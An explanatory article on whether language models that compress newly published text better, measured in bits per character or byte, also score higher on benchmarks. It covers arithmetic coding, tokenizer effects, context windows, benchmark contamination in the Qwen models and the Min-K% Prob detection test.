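# Predicting language models' benchmark scores from how well they compress unseen text

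## How is a language model scored as a compressor of text?

A language model is a program that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. A chatbot writes its replies by repeatedly using those probabilities to pick what comes next. Developers mostly compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

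One way to score a language model is to measure how well it predicts each token of an unseen text from the tokens before it. Information theory shows that the better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits it needs to store it, so the number of bits serves as the score. This takes less work than a benchmark because nobody has to write questions or mark answers, and the text can be as recent as an article published that morning.

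The claim under test is that, across models from different developers, those that need fewer bits to encode fresh text (text that appeared after the developers had collected their training data) also tend to do better on benchmarks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported this for 31 openly available models in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* and described the relation as almost linear. Such a link would be unsurprising within one model family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer releases and builds in largely the same way, since the larger models usually predict text better and answer questions better. Different developers use different training data, architectures and ways of splitting up text, so there is much less reason to expect one line to fit all their models.

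In 1999, Matt Mahoney proposed compression of a standard body of text as a test for machine intelligence in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* still pays anyone who beats the record for compressing a fixed gigabyte of Wikipedia, and its organisers treat compression ratios as measures of intelligence.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

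Before most language models process text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The developer fixes the tokenizer before training. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 characters per token when this model processes English web pages. At each position, the model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities summing to one.

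To score the model, an evaluator runs a text through it and looks up, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that came next. Scheibner and colleagues liken this to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human subjects to find out how predictable English is, except that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token instead of offering a guess.

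The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2, the penalty is zero for a token with probability 1, one bit for probability 1/2, and about ten bits for probability 1/1,000. Loss is the average penalty per token. Machine-learning software usually uses natural logarithms instead, which give the loss in nats; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

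Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to reduce its loss on an enormous collection of text. Measuring loss on new text therefore tests the model on the task it was trained to do.

### From prediction to compression

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, uses a model's probabilities to turn text into a compressed file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the string "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible first symbol, with each slice as wide as that symbol's probability. In the example, "A" has a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps the slice from 0 to 0.45. It then divides that slice in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second symbol given the first, and keeps the slice for "I",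 which runs from 0.09 to 0.36. The coder repeats this for the remaining symbols, then writes down a binary fraction that identifies the final interval. For "AIXI", that fraction takes seven binary digits.

Decompression runs the same procedure in reverse and recovers the text exactly. The receiver uses the same model to make the same slices, then finds the one that contains the number, which gives the first symbol. Given that symbol, the model supplies the slices for the second, and so on.

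The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities along the way. Every extra binary digit halves the region that a number can pin down, so an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w digits. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which gives

code length in bits = sum over all tokens of −log₂ p(token, given the tokens before it).

The right-hand side is the loss in base 2, summed instead of averaged. The coder adds about one bit for the whole text, and the rounding errors of a real computer add a negligible amount, so evaluators don't run the coder. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), a benchmark that scores models on newly published text, sums the logarithms and calls the result the ideal code length.

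Suppose a tokenizer splits the phrase "The cat sat on" into four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 (invented for this example). The interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64, then 1/128. The tokens take 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 7. More probable tokens take fewer bits, so a model that gave "sat" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8 would save two bits.

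### Bits per character, bits per byte and compression rate

A total of 7 bits is hard to interpret without the length of the text. The phrase has 14 characters, counting spaces, so the model needs 0.5 bits per character (BPC), the measure Huang and colleagues use.

Bits per byte (BPB) divides the same total by the size of the text in UTF-8, the usual format for storing text. UTF-8 uses one byte, which is eight bits, for an unaccented Latin letter, a digit or a space, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. For plain English, bits per byte and bits per character are therefore almost equal. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large public training dataset, recommends bytes because Unicode leaves it ambiguous what counts as one character. An accented letter, for example, can be a single symbol or a letter followed by a separate accent. However, *Apples to Apples?*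 (2026) points out that the same content takes different numbers of bytes in different scripts, which distorts comparisons between languages. This distortion doesn't matter when every model is scored on the same text.

Compression rate (CR) expresses the code length as a percentage of the original size. The 14 bytes of the example occupy 112 bits before compression, and 7 is 6.25% of 112. The conversion is

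CR = BPB ÷ 8 × 100.

In the July 2026 round of *Uncheatable Eval*, Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model with 31 billion parameters, had an average CR of 6.00%, or 0.48 BPB, over 14 kinds of text. It needed about 0.25 BPB for C++ code but 0.73 for English fiction. By comparison, Delétang and colleagues found that gzip, an ordinary file compressor, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 32.3% of its size, or 2.6 BPB. According to Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), Shannon's experiments put the limit for human guessers between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, though Shannon used a simplified alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

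### Why bits per token will not do

Training software reports loss per token, but this can't be compared directly between models with different tokenizers, because their tokens are different units. Suppose a second model's tokenizer cuts "The cat sat on" into seven shorter tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 1/2. Its total is again 7 bits.

| Measure | Four tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|
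| Total code length | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Bits per token | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.21 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 3.36 | 2.00 |
| BPC and BPB | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compression rate | 6.25% | 6.25% |

By loss or perplexity the second model looks far better. It has only spread the same cost over more pieces.

Real tokenizers produce the same effect. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tested a new rule for building a vocabulary. Perplexity on held-out text fell 13%, from 312.78 to 271.47, but BPC improved by only 1%. The new tokenizer split the same text into slightly more tokens, each a little easier to predict, and perplexity magnified the difference because it is an exponential. The gap can be much larger between vocabularies of very different sizes. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) analyses a contest in which some entrants used 1,024 possible tokens,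 averaging about 2.4 bytes each, and others used 8,192, averaging about 3.7. At 1.1 BPB, an entry with the smaller vocabulary would score about 2.6 bits per token, and one with the larger vocabulary about 4.1.

Loss in nats per token is converted to bits per byte (BPB) by multiplying it by the number of tokens per byte and dividing by ln 2. *The Pile* reports 0.29335 tokens per byte for GPT-2's tokenizer on the Pile's text, so a loss of 2 nats per token corresponds to 0.85 BPB. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses the same product to argue that BPB scores the tokenizer and the model as a pair, and so is not perfectly neutral between tokenizers. BPB still gives every model the same denominator, unlike loss per token.

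### The size of the model

The score doesn't include the size of the model, although anyone decompressing one of these files would need a copy of it. In tests by Delétang and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B compresses the gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size. The model's 70 billion parameters take two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. Including them raises the compressed size to 14,008% of the original.

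Compression contests normally count the decompressor's size as part of the compressed size. Mahoney explains that without this rule, a contestant could put the test file inside a very large decompressor and compress the file to nothing. The Hutter Prize has the same rule, which almost automatically excludes large pretrained networks.

Huang and colleagues leave the parameters out because, they argue, their size becomes negligible once a model compresses enough text. That is true in principle, but it can take a great deal of text. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, saving 0.01 bits on every byte, would have to compress about 800 terabytes to make up for its extra size. A better reason to leave the parameters out is that these studies measure how well a model predicts, and nobody intends to distribute the compressed files. The studies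 need the size rule only to protect against memorising, and fresh text can supply most of that protection, because a model cannot contain an article that did not exist when its training ended. Mahoney had already named unpublished data as the alternative to counting the decompressor, but he rejected it because he wanted results that anyone could verify.

This protection is incomplete because new articles quote old ones and developers do not always disclose when they stopped collecting data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their test texts were absent from training. The presence of test material in training data, known as contamination, makes a model's compression score look better than it should, just as it does with a benchmark score.

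Leaving model size out of the score also means that a model with one billion parameters ties with one that has a hundred billion if they predict equally well. In practice, larger models nearly always predict better, so size still affects all of the comparisons that follow.

### Base models and post-trained models

Developers first pretrain a language model on raw text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it gets. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. For OLMo 2 7B, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and answers. Preference optimisation then pushed the model towards the better of two candidate answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same order of stages for both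 a version that reasons at length and a conversational one.

Compression studies mostly score base models. Huang and colleagues argue that a post-trained model is no longer a general-purpose compressor, because it has learned to predict answers to queries rather than arbitrary text. Base models follow instructions poorly, so evaluators put a few solved examples in the prompt or compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. Tan and colleagues compare probabilities on MMLU, taking the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer. A relation found among base models may not hold for post-trained models, which are the ones nearly everyone uses.

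### Measuring the relation

Each model is a point on a graph, with its bits on one axis and its benchmark score on the other. The Pearson correlation, which Huang and colleagues use, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation, which Tan and colleagues use, has the same range but depends only on the models' order on each axis, such as whether the model with the fewest bits has the highest score. Since fewer bits are better, a strong relation gives a value close to −1. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical distance, in benchmark points, between the models' actual scores and the scores a fitted line predicts.

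Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation and RMSE can disagree. Suppose four models with 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 BPB score 30, 32, 36 and 70 on a benchmark. Each model with lower BPB scores higher, so the Spearman correlation is −1. The Pearson correlation is only about −0.85, because the last score is far higher than the trend in the first three would suggest, and the RMSE of a straight-line fit is nearly 9 points. BPB therefore ranks these models correctly, but a straight line fitted to it predicts their scores poorly.

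## What did the first study across model families find?

Before 2024, most of the evidence that better prediction goes with better benchmark scores came from comparisons within a single model family, either between small and large models of one release or between checkpoints saved during training. These comparisons don't show whether loss helps in choosing between, say, a Meta model and an Alibaba one.

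Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, came close to testing whether loss predicts benchmark scores across model families. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English and Chinese text and found that its loss on English web pages closely tracked its average score on five English benchmarks throughout training. They argued that loss should also work for comparing different developers' models, and measured the perplexity of 13 open models on Chinese web text that appeared after 1 September 2023. But they did not plot those perplexities against the same models' benchmark scores.

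Two earlier comparisons across developers found a less consistent relationship between how well models predict text and how well they do on benchmarks. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) covered 30 models and found that the ones that predicted text best were mostly not the ones that did best on its main tasks. Part of its test text came from the Pile, which only some of the developers had trained on. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) reported a high correlation between perplexity on Wikipedia and factual accuracy among GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT models, with some clear exceptions. For example, OPT-66B is eleven times the size of GPT-J-6B and was more accurate (57.7% against 53.5%), but its perplexity was slightly higher (7.6 against 7.4).

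Earlier work had already compared loss with accuracy across developers. Huang and colleagues added a common unit, bits per character (BPC), and text recent enough that few of the models could have been trained on it. They also used a separate text for each kind of skill and a much more varied set of models.

### How the study worked

The 31 models are all base models and belong to 15 series. Nineteen are general-purpose models with 6 to 72 billion parameters, nine specialise in code and three in mathematics. Most have the standard transformer design, but Mixtral-8x7B uses only part of its network for each token, and Jamba-52B combines transformer layers with Mamba layers. Huang and colleagues tested the general-purpose models in all three areas and the specialised models only in their own.

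| Area | Text to compress | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and commonsense | 131 million characters of web pages from Common Crawl, September to October 2023 | NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU |
| Coding | 98 million characters of mainly Python code from GitHub, June to September 2023 | HumanEval, MBPP, DS-1000 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 101 million characters of mathematics papers from arXiv, September to October 2023 | GSM8K, MATH, SAT-Math, MMLU-Math |

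In the coding benchmarks, models write short programs. GSM8K has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps each, and MATH has harder competition problems.

A model compresses text better when it can use more of the preceding text, but none of these benchmarks has prompts longer than 2,048 tokens. Huang and colleagues therefore limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context in both the compression and benchmark tests. To measure compression, they moved this window along the text 512 tokens at a time, so most tokens had plenty of context.

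The study used the newest text available, but the models may have already seen some of it in training. Common Crawl dates a page by when its software fetched it, and the page itself may be years older. Jamba and StarCoder2 came out in 2024, late enough that their developers could have collected some of the same text.

### The results

In every area, the models lie close to a straight line.

| Area | Models in the fit | Pearson correlation | RMSE (points) | RMSE from guessing the average (points) |
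|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and commonsense | 19 | −0.935 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Coding | 28 | −0.937 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 19 | −0.953 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Overall | 19 | −0.93 | 3.1 | 8.5 |

The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the error from guessing the average score for every model, regardless of BPC. For knowledge, the line cuts the typical error from 5.4 points to 1.9. Huang and colleagues point out that small changes to a prompt can easily move a score by two points, so the fit could hardly have been much better.

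Huang and colleagues did not fit any single line to all 31 models. Each specialist model was included in only one area, and the overall figures match a fit to the 19 general-purpose models that weights each area equally. Huang and colleagues also measured the errors on the same models they used to fit the lines, so predictions for a new model could easily be further off.

A few of the models in the knowledge area show how closely the scores follow the line:

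| Model | BPC | Average score | Score on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.649 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.620 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama-1-13B | 0.609 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.581 | 55.7 | 58.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.559 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.527 | 63.1 | 65.8 |

The line falls by about 1.4 points for every extra 0.01 BPC. It is steeper in the other two areas, at about 2.4 points for coding and 2.5 for mathematics. BPC easily separates Falcon-7B from Llama-2-70B, but it can put closer pairs in the wrong order. Llama-2-13B's BPC is 0.039 lower than Qwen-14B's, so it should score more than five points higher based on the slope, but it scores 0.4 points lower.

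The nineteen models also provide less evidence than nineteen independent models would, because models from one series are built in much the same way, and Llama-1 alone supplies four of them. Even if they were all independent, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of −0.935 would run from about −0.84 to −0.98. The eight models with the lowest BPC all have at least 30 billion parameters, so much of the linear trend reflects the difference between large and small models.

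Huang and colleagues did not expect scores on single benchmarks to track BPC so closely, because one benchmark is usually a noisy measure of ability. The correlations range from −0.881 for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, to −0.951 for TriviaQA. HellaSwag has the weakest correlation but also the smallest RMSE, 1.6 points. All 19 models score between 75 and 85 on it, so there is little variation for BPC to explain. GSM8K has a stronger correlation, −0.922, but the scores in the fit range from 4 to 61 and the RMSE is 6.8 points.

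*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) has since retested the coding result, on the grounds that code, unlike ordinary language, follows strict formal rules.

### Qwen and contamination

Three Qwen models from Alibaba score about 9, 12 and 15 points higher in mathematics than the line predicts. Huang and colleagues concluded that these models had probably been trained on benchmark material, and left them out of the mathematics fit.

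GSM8K and MATH each have a training split for developers to train on and a test split for scoring. A model that has trained on the test split may reproduce memorised answers. According to Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, using the training split is acceptable but can make comparisons unfair if developers don't disclose it. Training on either split can raise a model's benchmark score without making it better at predicting text in general, which can put the model above the line.

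Wei and colleagues measured how large that lift can be by training an early checkpoint of their own model on one billion more tokens from exercises that resembled the benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 6.9 to 40.7, while its loss on English web text got worse, from 1.86 to 2.09.

Huang and colleagues looked for contamination with Min-K% Prob, a test from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). The test assumes that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that text from the training data contains fewer. It takes the k% of a text's tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues flip the sign, so a low score suggests that the model has seen the text.

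They set k to 20, the value that worked best for Shi and colleagues, so only two tokens count in a ten-token sentence. If the model gives those two tokens probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/250, the score is about 9 bits. With probabilities of 1/8 and 1/4, the score would be 2.5 bits, and the sentence would be more likely to have come from the training data.

On GSM8K and MATH, the Qwen models had far lower scores than all the other models. Huang and colleagues inferred that Qwen's training data may have included the training splits of both benchmarks and even the test split of MATH. They saw nothing abnormal in the knowledge or coding benchmarks.

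### How far to trust the test

Min-K% Prob does not reliably show whether a model was trained on a particular text. Shi and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the models had probably been trained on, and on articles from 2023 onwards, which they could not have been. Given one article of each kind, the test picked the older one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

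Even that success may have had little to do with training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) compared seen and unseen text from the same sources in the Pile, so the two did not differ in date. Except on computer code, none of the five methods tested, including Min-K% Prob, scored above 60%. Duan, Suri and colleagues concluded that the earlier test had mostly measured how well methods could tell old articles from new ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports the same drop for Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia, from nearly 70% to about 50%.

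Benchmark questions are probably easier to detect than ordinary web pages. When Shi and colleagues planted some in a training set, their test distinguished them from unplanted questions 86% of the time, though plain loss did nearly as well at 84%. Shi's and Duan's teams both found that detection improves when a model sees the same text repeatedly, as it might if a developer trained it on a benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared the scores of whole benchmarks, rather than single texts, across many models, and the Qwen models stood out clearly. However, a low score can't show whether a model saw these exact questions or many similar ones.

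Min-K%++, a later refinement of the method, adjusts each token's log-probability for the average and spread across the whole vocabulary at that position, as *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes it. *Gap-K%* (2026) still counts both the original method and Min-K%++ among the best existing methods. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows that stronger tests can succeed on pretrained language models, but they require training extra models for comparison, which takes a lot of compute.

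Evidence besides Min-K% Prob also suggests that Qwen models saw benchmark data in training. A model that has seen neither split of GSM8K should have about the same loss on both. Wei and colleagues measured losses of 1.38 on the training split and 1.36 on the test split for Llama-2-13B, but 0.42 and 1.03 for Qwen-14B. Xu and colleagues cut benchmark examples off at five random points and checked whether models could reproduce the next five tokens exactly. Qwen-1.8B, a smaller model from the same family, succeeded at all five points in 223 examples from GSM8K's training split, 67 from MATH's training split and 25 from MATH's test split. The Qwen models therefore very likely trained on GSM8K's training split or something close to it, but there is less evidence that they saw MATH's test questions.

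### What leaving Qwen out changes

Removing suspect models can be reasonable, but it also makes the remaining points fit a line more closely. Including the three Qwen models weakens the mathematics correlation from −0.953 to −0.894 and raises the RMSE from 3.1 points to 5.0. The fit that reproduces the overall correlation of −0.93 already includes Qwen, so the exclusion did not improve that figure. Without Qwen, it would be about −0.96.

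Contamination of GSM8K and MATH doesn't explain all of Qwen's advantage either. The next table, calculated from the published scores, shows how many points each Qwen model is above a line fitted to the other 19 models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | SAT-Math | MMLU-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 20 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| Qwen-72B | 21 | 18 | 17 | 3 |

Huang and colleagues report nothing suspicious about SAT-Math, but the Qwen models are well above the line there too. They are close to it only on MMLU-Math, where the evaluators compare the probabilities of the possible answers. On the other three benchmarks, the model has to write its answer out. Practice on worked solutions may have made Qwen better at solving problems in writing, including problems it had never seen, or its training data may also have contained SAT questions. If the first explanation is right,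 Qwen is better at mathematics than expected from its BPC, and leaving Qwen out hides a real exception to the relation.

Whether to exclude Qwen also depends on what BPC is used for. Researchers studying underlying ability have a reason to drop models with inflated scores, but −0.894 and 5.0 points are the fairer figures for predicting a new model's score, because the person making the prediction usually doesn't know what the model was trained on.

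The outliers in coding are the three DeepSeek-Coder models, which score 4 to 8 points above the coding line. Huang and colleagues suspected that the developer had trained them on private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but kept these outliers in the analysis because they had no reliable way to check. Removing them would have changed the correlation only slightly, from −0.937 to −0.944.

That suspicion may be too narrow, since DeepSeek-LLM-67B, the same company's general-purpose model, is also about 8 points above the line. Jamba-52B is about 8 points below it, although Huang and colleagues cite its good fit as a sign that architecture doesn't matter. If Jamba had seen some of the test code during training, its BPC would be too low and it would fall below the line. That is only a guess, and StarCoderBase, an older model, is also about 7 points below the line.

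### The limits the authors set

Huang and colleagues call the linear relation a "universal principle", but they list conditions that make the claim much narrower. They studied only base models and used only short and medium-length prompts, so their results don't cover tasks with long documents. The relation also weakened when the text and the benchmarks covered different subjects.

The study also included only well-trained models, because poorly trained ones do badly on most benchmarks and their scores are largely noise. This probably helps the fit. Early in training, a model's BPC can fall a long way while its score on a hard benchmark stays close to zero, so a straight line would fit such models poorly.

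## How much does the result depend on how it is measured?

Anyone repeating the 2024 study has to choose a text, an amount of it, a context window and a format for the benchmark questions. The text and the question format matter most. Changing either can weaken a correlation of about −0.9 to between −0.6 and −0.7. The amount of text and the context window have smaller effects, provided they are the same for every model.

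### Matching the text to the benchmark

Huang and colleagues tried two deliberate mismatches: web pages with the mathematics benchmarks, and code with the knowledge benchmarks. Both correlations were much weaker than with matched text. The scores they published make it possible to calculate the Pearson correlation for every pairing, here across the 19 general-purpose models:

| Benchmarks | Web pages | Python code | Mathematics papers |
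|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and commonsense | −0.94 | −0.83 | −0.91 |
| Coding | −0.62 | −0.94 | −0.88 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −0.62 | −0.92 | −0.90 |

How well a model compresses web pages is a poor guide to its scores in coding and mathematics. Falcon-40B, for example, compresses web pages better than Mistral-7B does (0.593 bits per character against 0.605), but it compresses mathematics papers worse (0.482 against 0.443) and scores lower in mathematics (25.5 against 35.0).

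Text can still predict scores well when its subject differs from the benchmark's. Mathematics papers predict knowledge scores almost as well as web pages do, and code predicts mathematics scores slightly better than mathematics papers do. The code result depends on including the three Qwen models, which had probably trained on benchmark material. Without them, the correlations with mathematics scores are −0.97 for mathematics papers, −0.91 for code and −0.79 for web pages.

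Code and technical prose seem to draw on similar abilities. Tan and colleagues found the same grouping among 80 newer models. After they adjusted for each model's general strength, models that did unusually well on code also tended to do well on scientific papers (a correlation of 0.84), while results on code and news were unrelated.

Within an area, choosing text that more closely matches the benchmark may strengthen the correlation a little more. The strongest correlation among the three coding benchmarks is −0.946, for DS-1000, which covers data science. Huang and colleagues think this is because the popular GitHub repositories in their sample are mostly about data science and machine learning. MMLU draws heavily on exams and textbooks, and its correlation is −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with a small collection of textbooks from the internet. With only 19 models, that difference is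 weak evidence. The textbooks may also be old enough for many of the models to have trained on them.

Some tasks need both mathematical and coding skills. In the program-aided version of GSM8K, a model writes a short program for each word problem, and a computer runs it to get the answer. How well a model compresses a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicts these scores better than how well it compresses either alone.

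Compression can predict benchmark scores poorly even when the text is well matched to the benchmark. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* compares models' bits per character (BPC) on a single programming language with their scores on benchmarks in the same language. The fit is good for Python but poor for SQL, a database query language. The paper attributes this to the models having trained mainly on Python. Sample size may also have contributed, because the public test set has 7.1 million characters of Python and only 0.7 million of SQL.

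### How much text is enough

Huang and colleagues varied the size of their web sample from 50,000 to 100 million characters. The correlation with knowledge scores grew stronger up to about 3 million characters, roughly half a million English words, and then levelled off.

They also drew three samples of 131 million characters each from a pool of 1.3 billion. A model's BPC varied between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.002, which corresponds to 0.3 points on the knowledge line. Comparisons between models are probably even less noisy, because a sample with harder pages raises every model's BPC. Sampling noise therefore can't explain a misordered pair such as Qwen-14B and Llama-2-13B, which are 0.039 BPC apart.

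### Context windows

Models predict the later parts of a document better because the earlier parts have already introduced its subject, names and notation. Tan and colleagues measured this effect on scientific papers with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The compression rate was 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points (0.10 to 0.14 BPB) lower between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a paper than in its second kilobyte. For comparison, Falcon-7B and Llama-2-70B differ by 0.12 BPC on web pages. If a study gave some models much longer context windows than others, those models could easily seem more capable just because they had more context.

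The length of the window can also change which model compresses better. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B is a recurrent model, which stores earlier text in a fixed-size memory, while Qwen3-8B can use every earlier token in its window. RWKV's compression rate is 0.07 points better than Qwen's in the second kilobyte but 0.37 points worse after 16 kilobytes. A short window suits a comparison with short benchmarks, but it would make recurrent models look too strong in a comparison with long-document tasks.

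An evaluator also has to decide how to move the window through the text. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,900 tokens would leave the first token of each block with no context and the average token with about 950 tokens. Huang and colleagues instead move the window 512 tokens at a time and, after the first window, score only the last 512 tokens in each, so each of those tokens has at least 1,388 tokens before it. This takes almost four times as much computation as using separate blocks.

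*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* moves the window by a quarter of its length, so each newly scored token has at least three quarters of a window as context. But the window is each model's own context length, so models with long windows keep their advantage. Huang and colleagues remove most of that advantage by giving every model a 1,900-token window, though the amount of text it holds still depends on the tokenizer. It holds 7,600 characters if tokens average four characters, and 9,500 if they average five.

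A window can also be too long for a model. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) reports that one small model scored 0.600 BPB on code in the main comparison but 0.843 in fixed windows of 2,048 bytes. Its normal span of 512 tokens covered about 900 bytes of code, so the fixed windows were much longer than the spans it had trained on.

### Tokenizers

Measuring compression per character or per byte gives the same correlation as long as every model compresses the same text. A length limit in tokens can lead models to compress different text, because a document that fits the limit with one tokenizer may be too long with another. Tan and colleagues therefore cut each document to at most 3,584 tokens under all eight tokenizers they check, and give every model the same shortened text.

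BPC slightly overstates the number of bits a model needs, because most strings can be tokenized in more than one way. The model gives each tokenization some probability, and the string's true probability is the sum of these, but evaluators count only the tokenizer's default tokenization. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "b", "c", "ab", "ca" and "cab", which allows four tokenizations of "cab": as one token, as "ca" and "b", as "c" and "ab", or as three letters.

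The number of spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text, so the exact total is impractical to calculate. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Chirkova and colleagues instead sampled alternative spellings to estimate the total for GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. The correction was usually below 0.5%. On Wikipedia, for instance, it lowered GPT-2's BPC from 1.1076 to 1.1026.

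On the web pages in the 2024 study, a 0.5% correction would be about 0.003 BPC, or 0.4 points on the knowledge line. Only the difference between two models' corrections affects their comparison, and unusual text can make that difference larger. On transcripts of White House speeches, for example, the correction was 2.0% for GPT-2 and 0.2% for BLOOM.

A more serious problem is that a tokenizer can change BPB without changing what a model can do. Schaeffer and Koyejo demonstrate this with untrained models that give every token the same probability. Such a model's score is

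BPB = tokens per byte × log₂(vocabulary size).

GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens and produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on the Pile, so an untrained model using it would score about 4.6 bits per byte (BPB). An untrained model that predicts one byte at a time would score 8. The first score is better because GPT-2's tokenizer already contains common words and word fragments.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also tested 85 trained models with the same network design and training documents but different tokenizers. They measured BPB on the benchmarks' own problems and answers. The Pearson correlation between BPB and scores was only −0.30 for GSM8K, −0.28 for HumanEval, −0.22 for MBPP and +0.02 for BLiMP, a test of grammar.

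These models are all small, with 1 to 1.6 billion parameters, and their scores vary only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeated runs of the same model would. That much noise weakens any correlation, so the result doesn't undermine comparisons between models as different as Falcon-7B and Llama-2-70B, where size and training data matter far more than the tokenizer. But when two models are close, a small lead in bits per byte may come from the tokenizer alone.

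### The format of the questions

Evaluators can ask a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the standard format for MMLU, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, the prompt contained only the question, and the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability, after an adjustment for length.

MMLU's correlation with BPC on web pages is −0.890 when the answer options are hidden, but only −0.66 for the published scores, which use the standard format with the options listed. The typical error of the fitted line also rises from 2.1 points to 9.8, partly because scores are more spread out in the standard format.

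| Model | BPC | Options hidden | Options listed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.649 | 41.9 | 27.7 | −14 |
| Llama-1-7B | 0.629 | 43.1 | 35.0 | −8 |
| Yi-6B | 0.638 | 45.8 | 64.0 | +18 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.527 | 54.6 | 69.4 | +15 |
| Yi-34B | 0.572 | 55.0 | 76.4 | +21 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.557 | 54.5 | 77.4 | +23 |

Falcon-7B's score drops almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The two Yi and three Qwen models gain about 20 points on average and account for most of the weakening of the correlation, which is −0.87 without them.

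The number of solved examples in the prompt can also affect the score. For one of the models in *Models Know Models Best* (2026), going from no examples to ten lowers the MMLU score from 42% to 32% with lettered options, but raises it from 34% to 38% when the options are hidden.

Huang and colleagues suspect that Yi and Qwen overfitted to multiple-choice questions. They cite DeepSeek's finding that extra multiple-choice training raised scores on such benchmarks by more than 10 points but did not improve scores on TriviaQA, where models write out their answers. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) describes a more direct experiment, in which fine-tuning some models on multiple-choice questions recreated the gap between newer and older models, and fine-tuning all of them removed it. On ARC and HellaSwag, where evaluators usually hide the options, no model family seemed to have an unfair advantage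 until the researchers listed the options. This suggests that the newer models had practised the format rather than memorised the test questions. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, newer and older models trained with the same amount of compute get the same MMLU accuracy after an adjustment for such practice.

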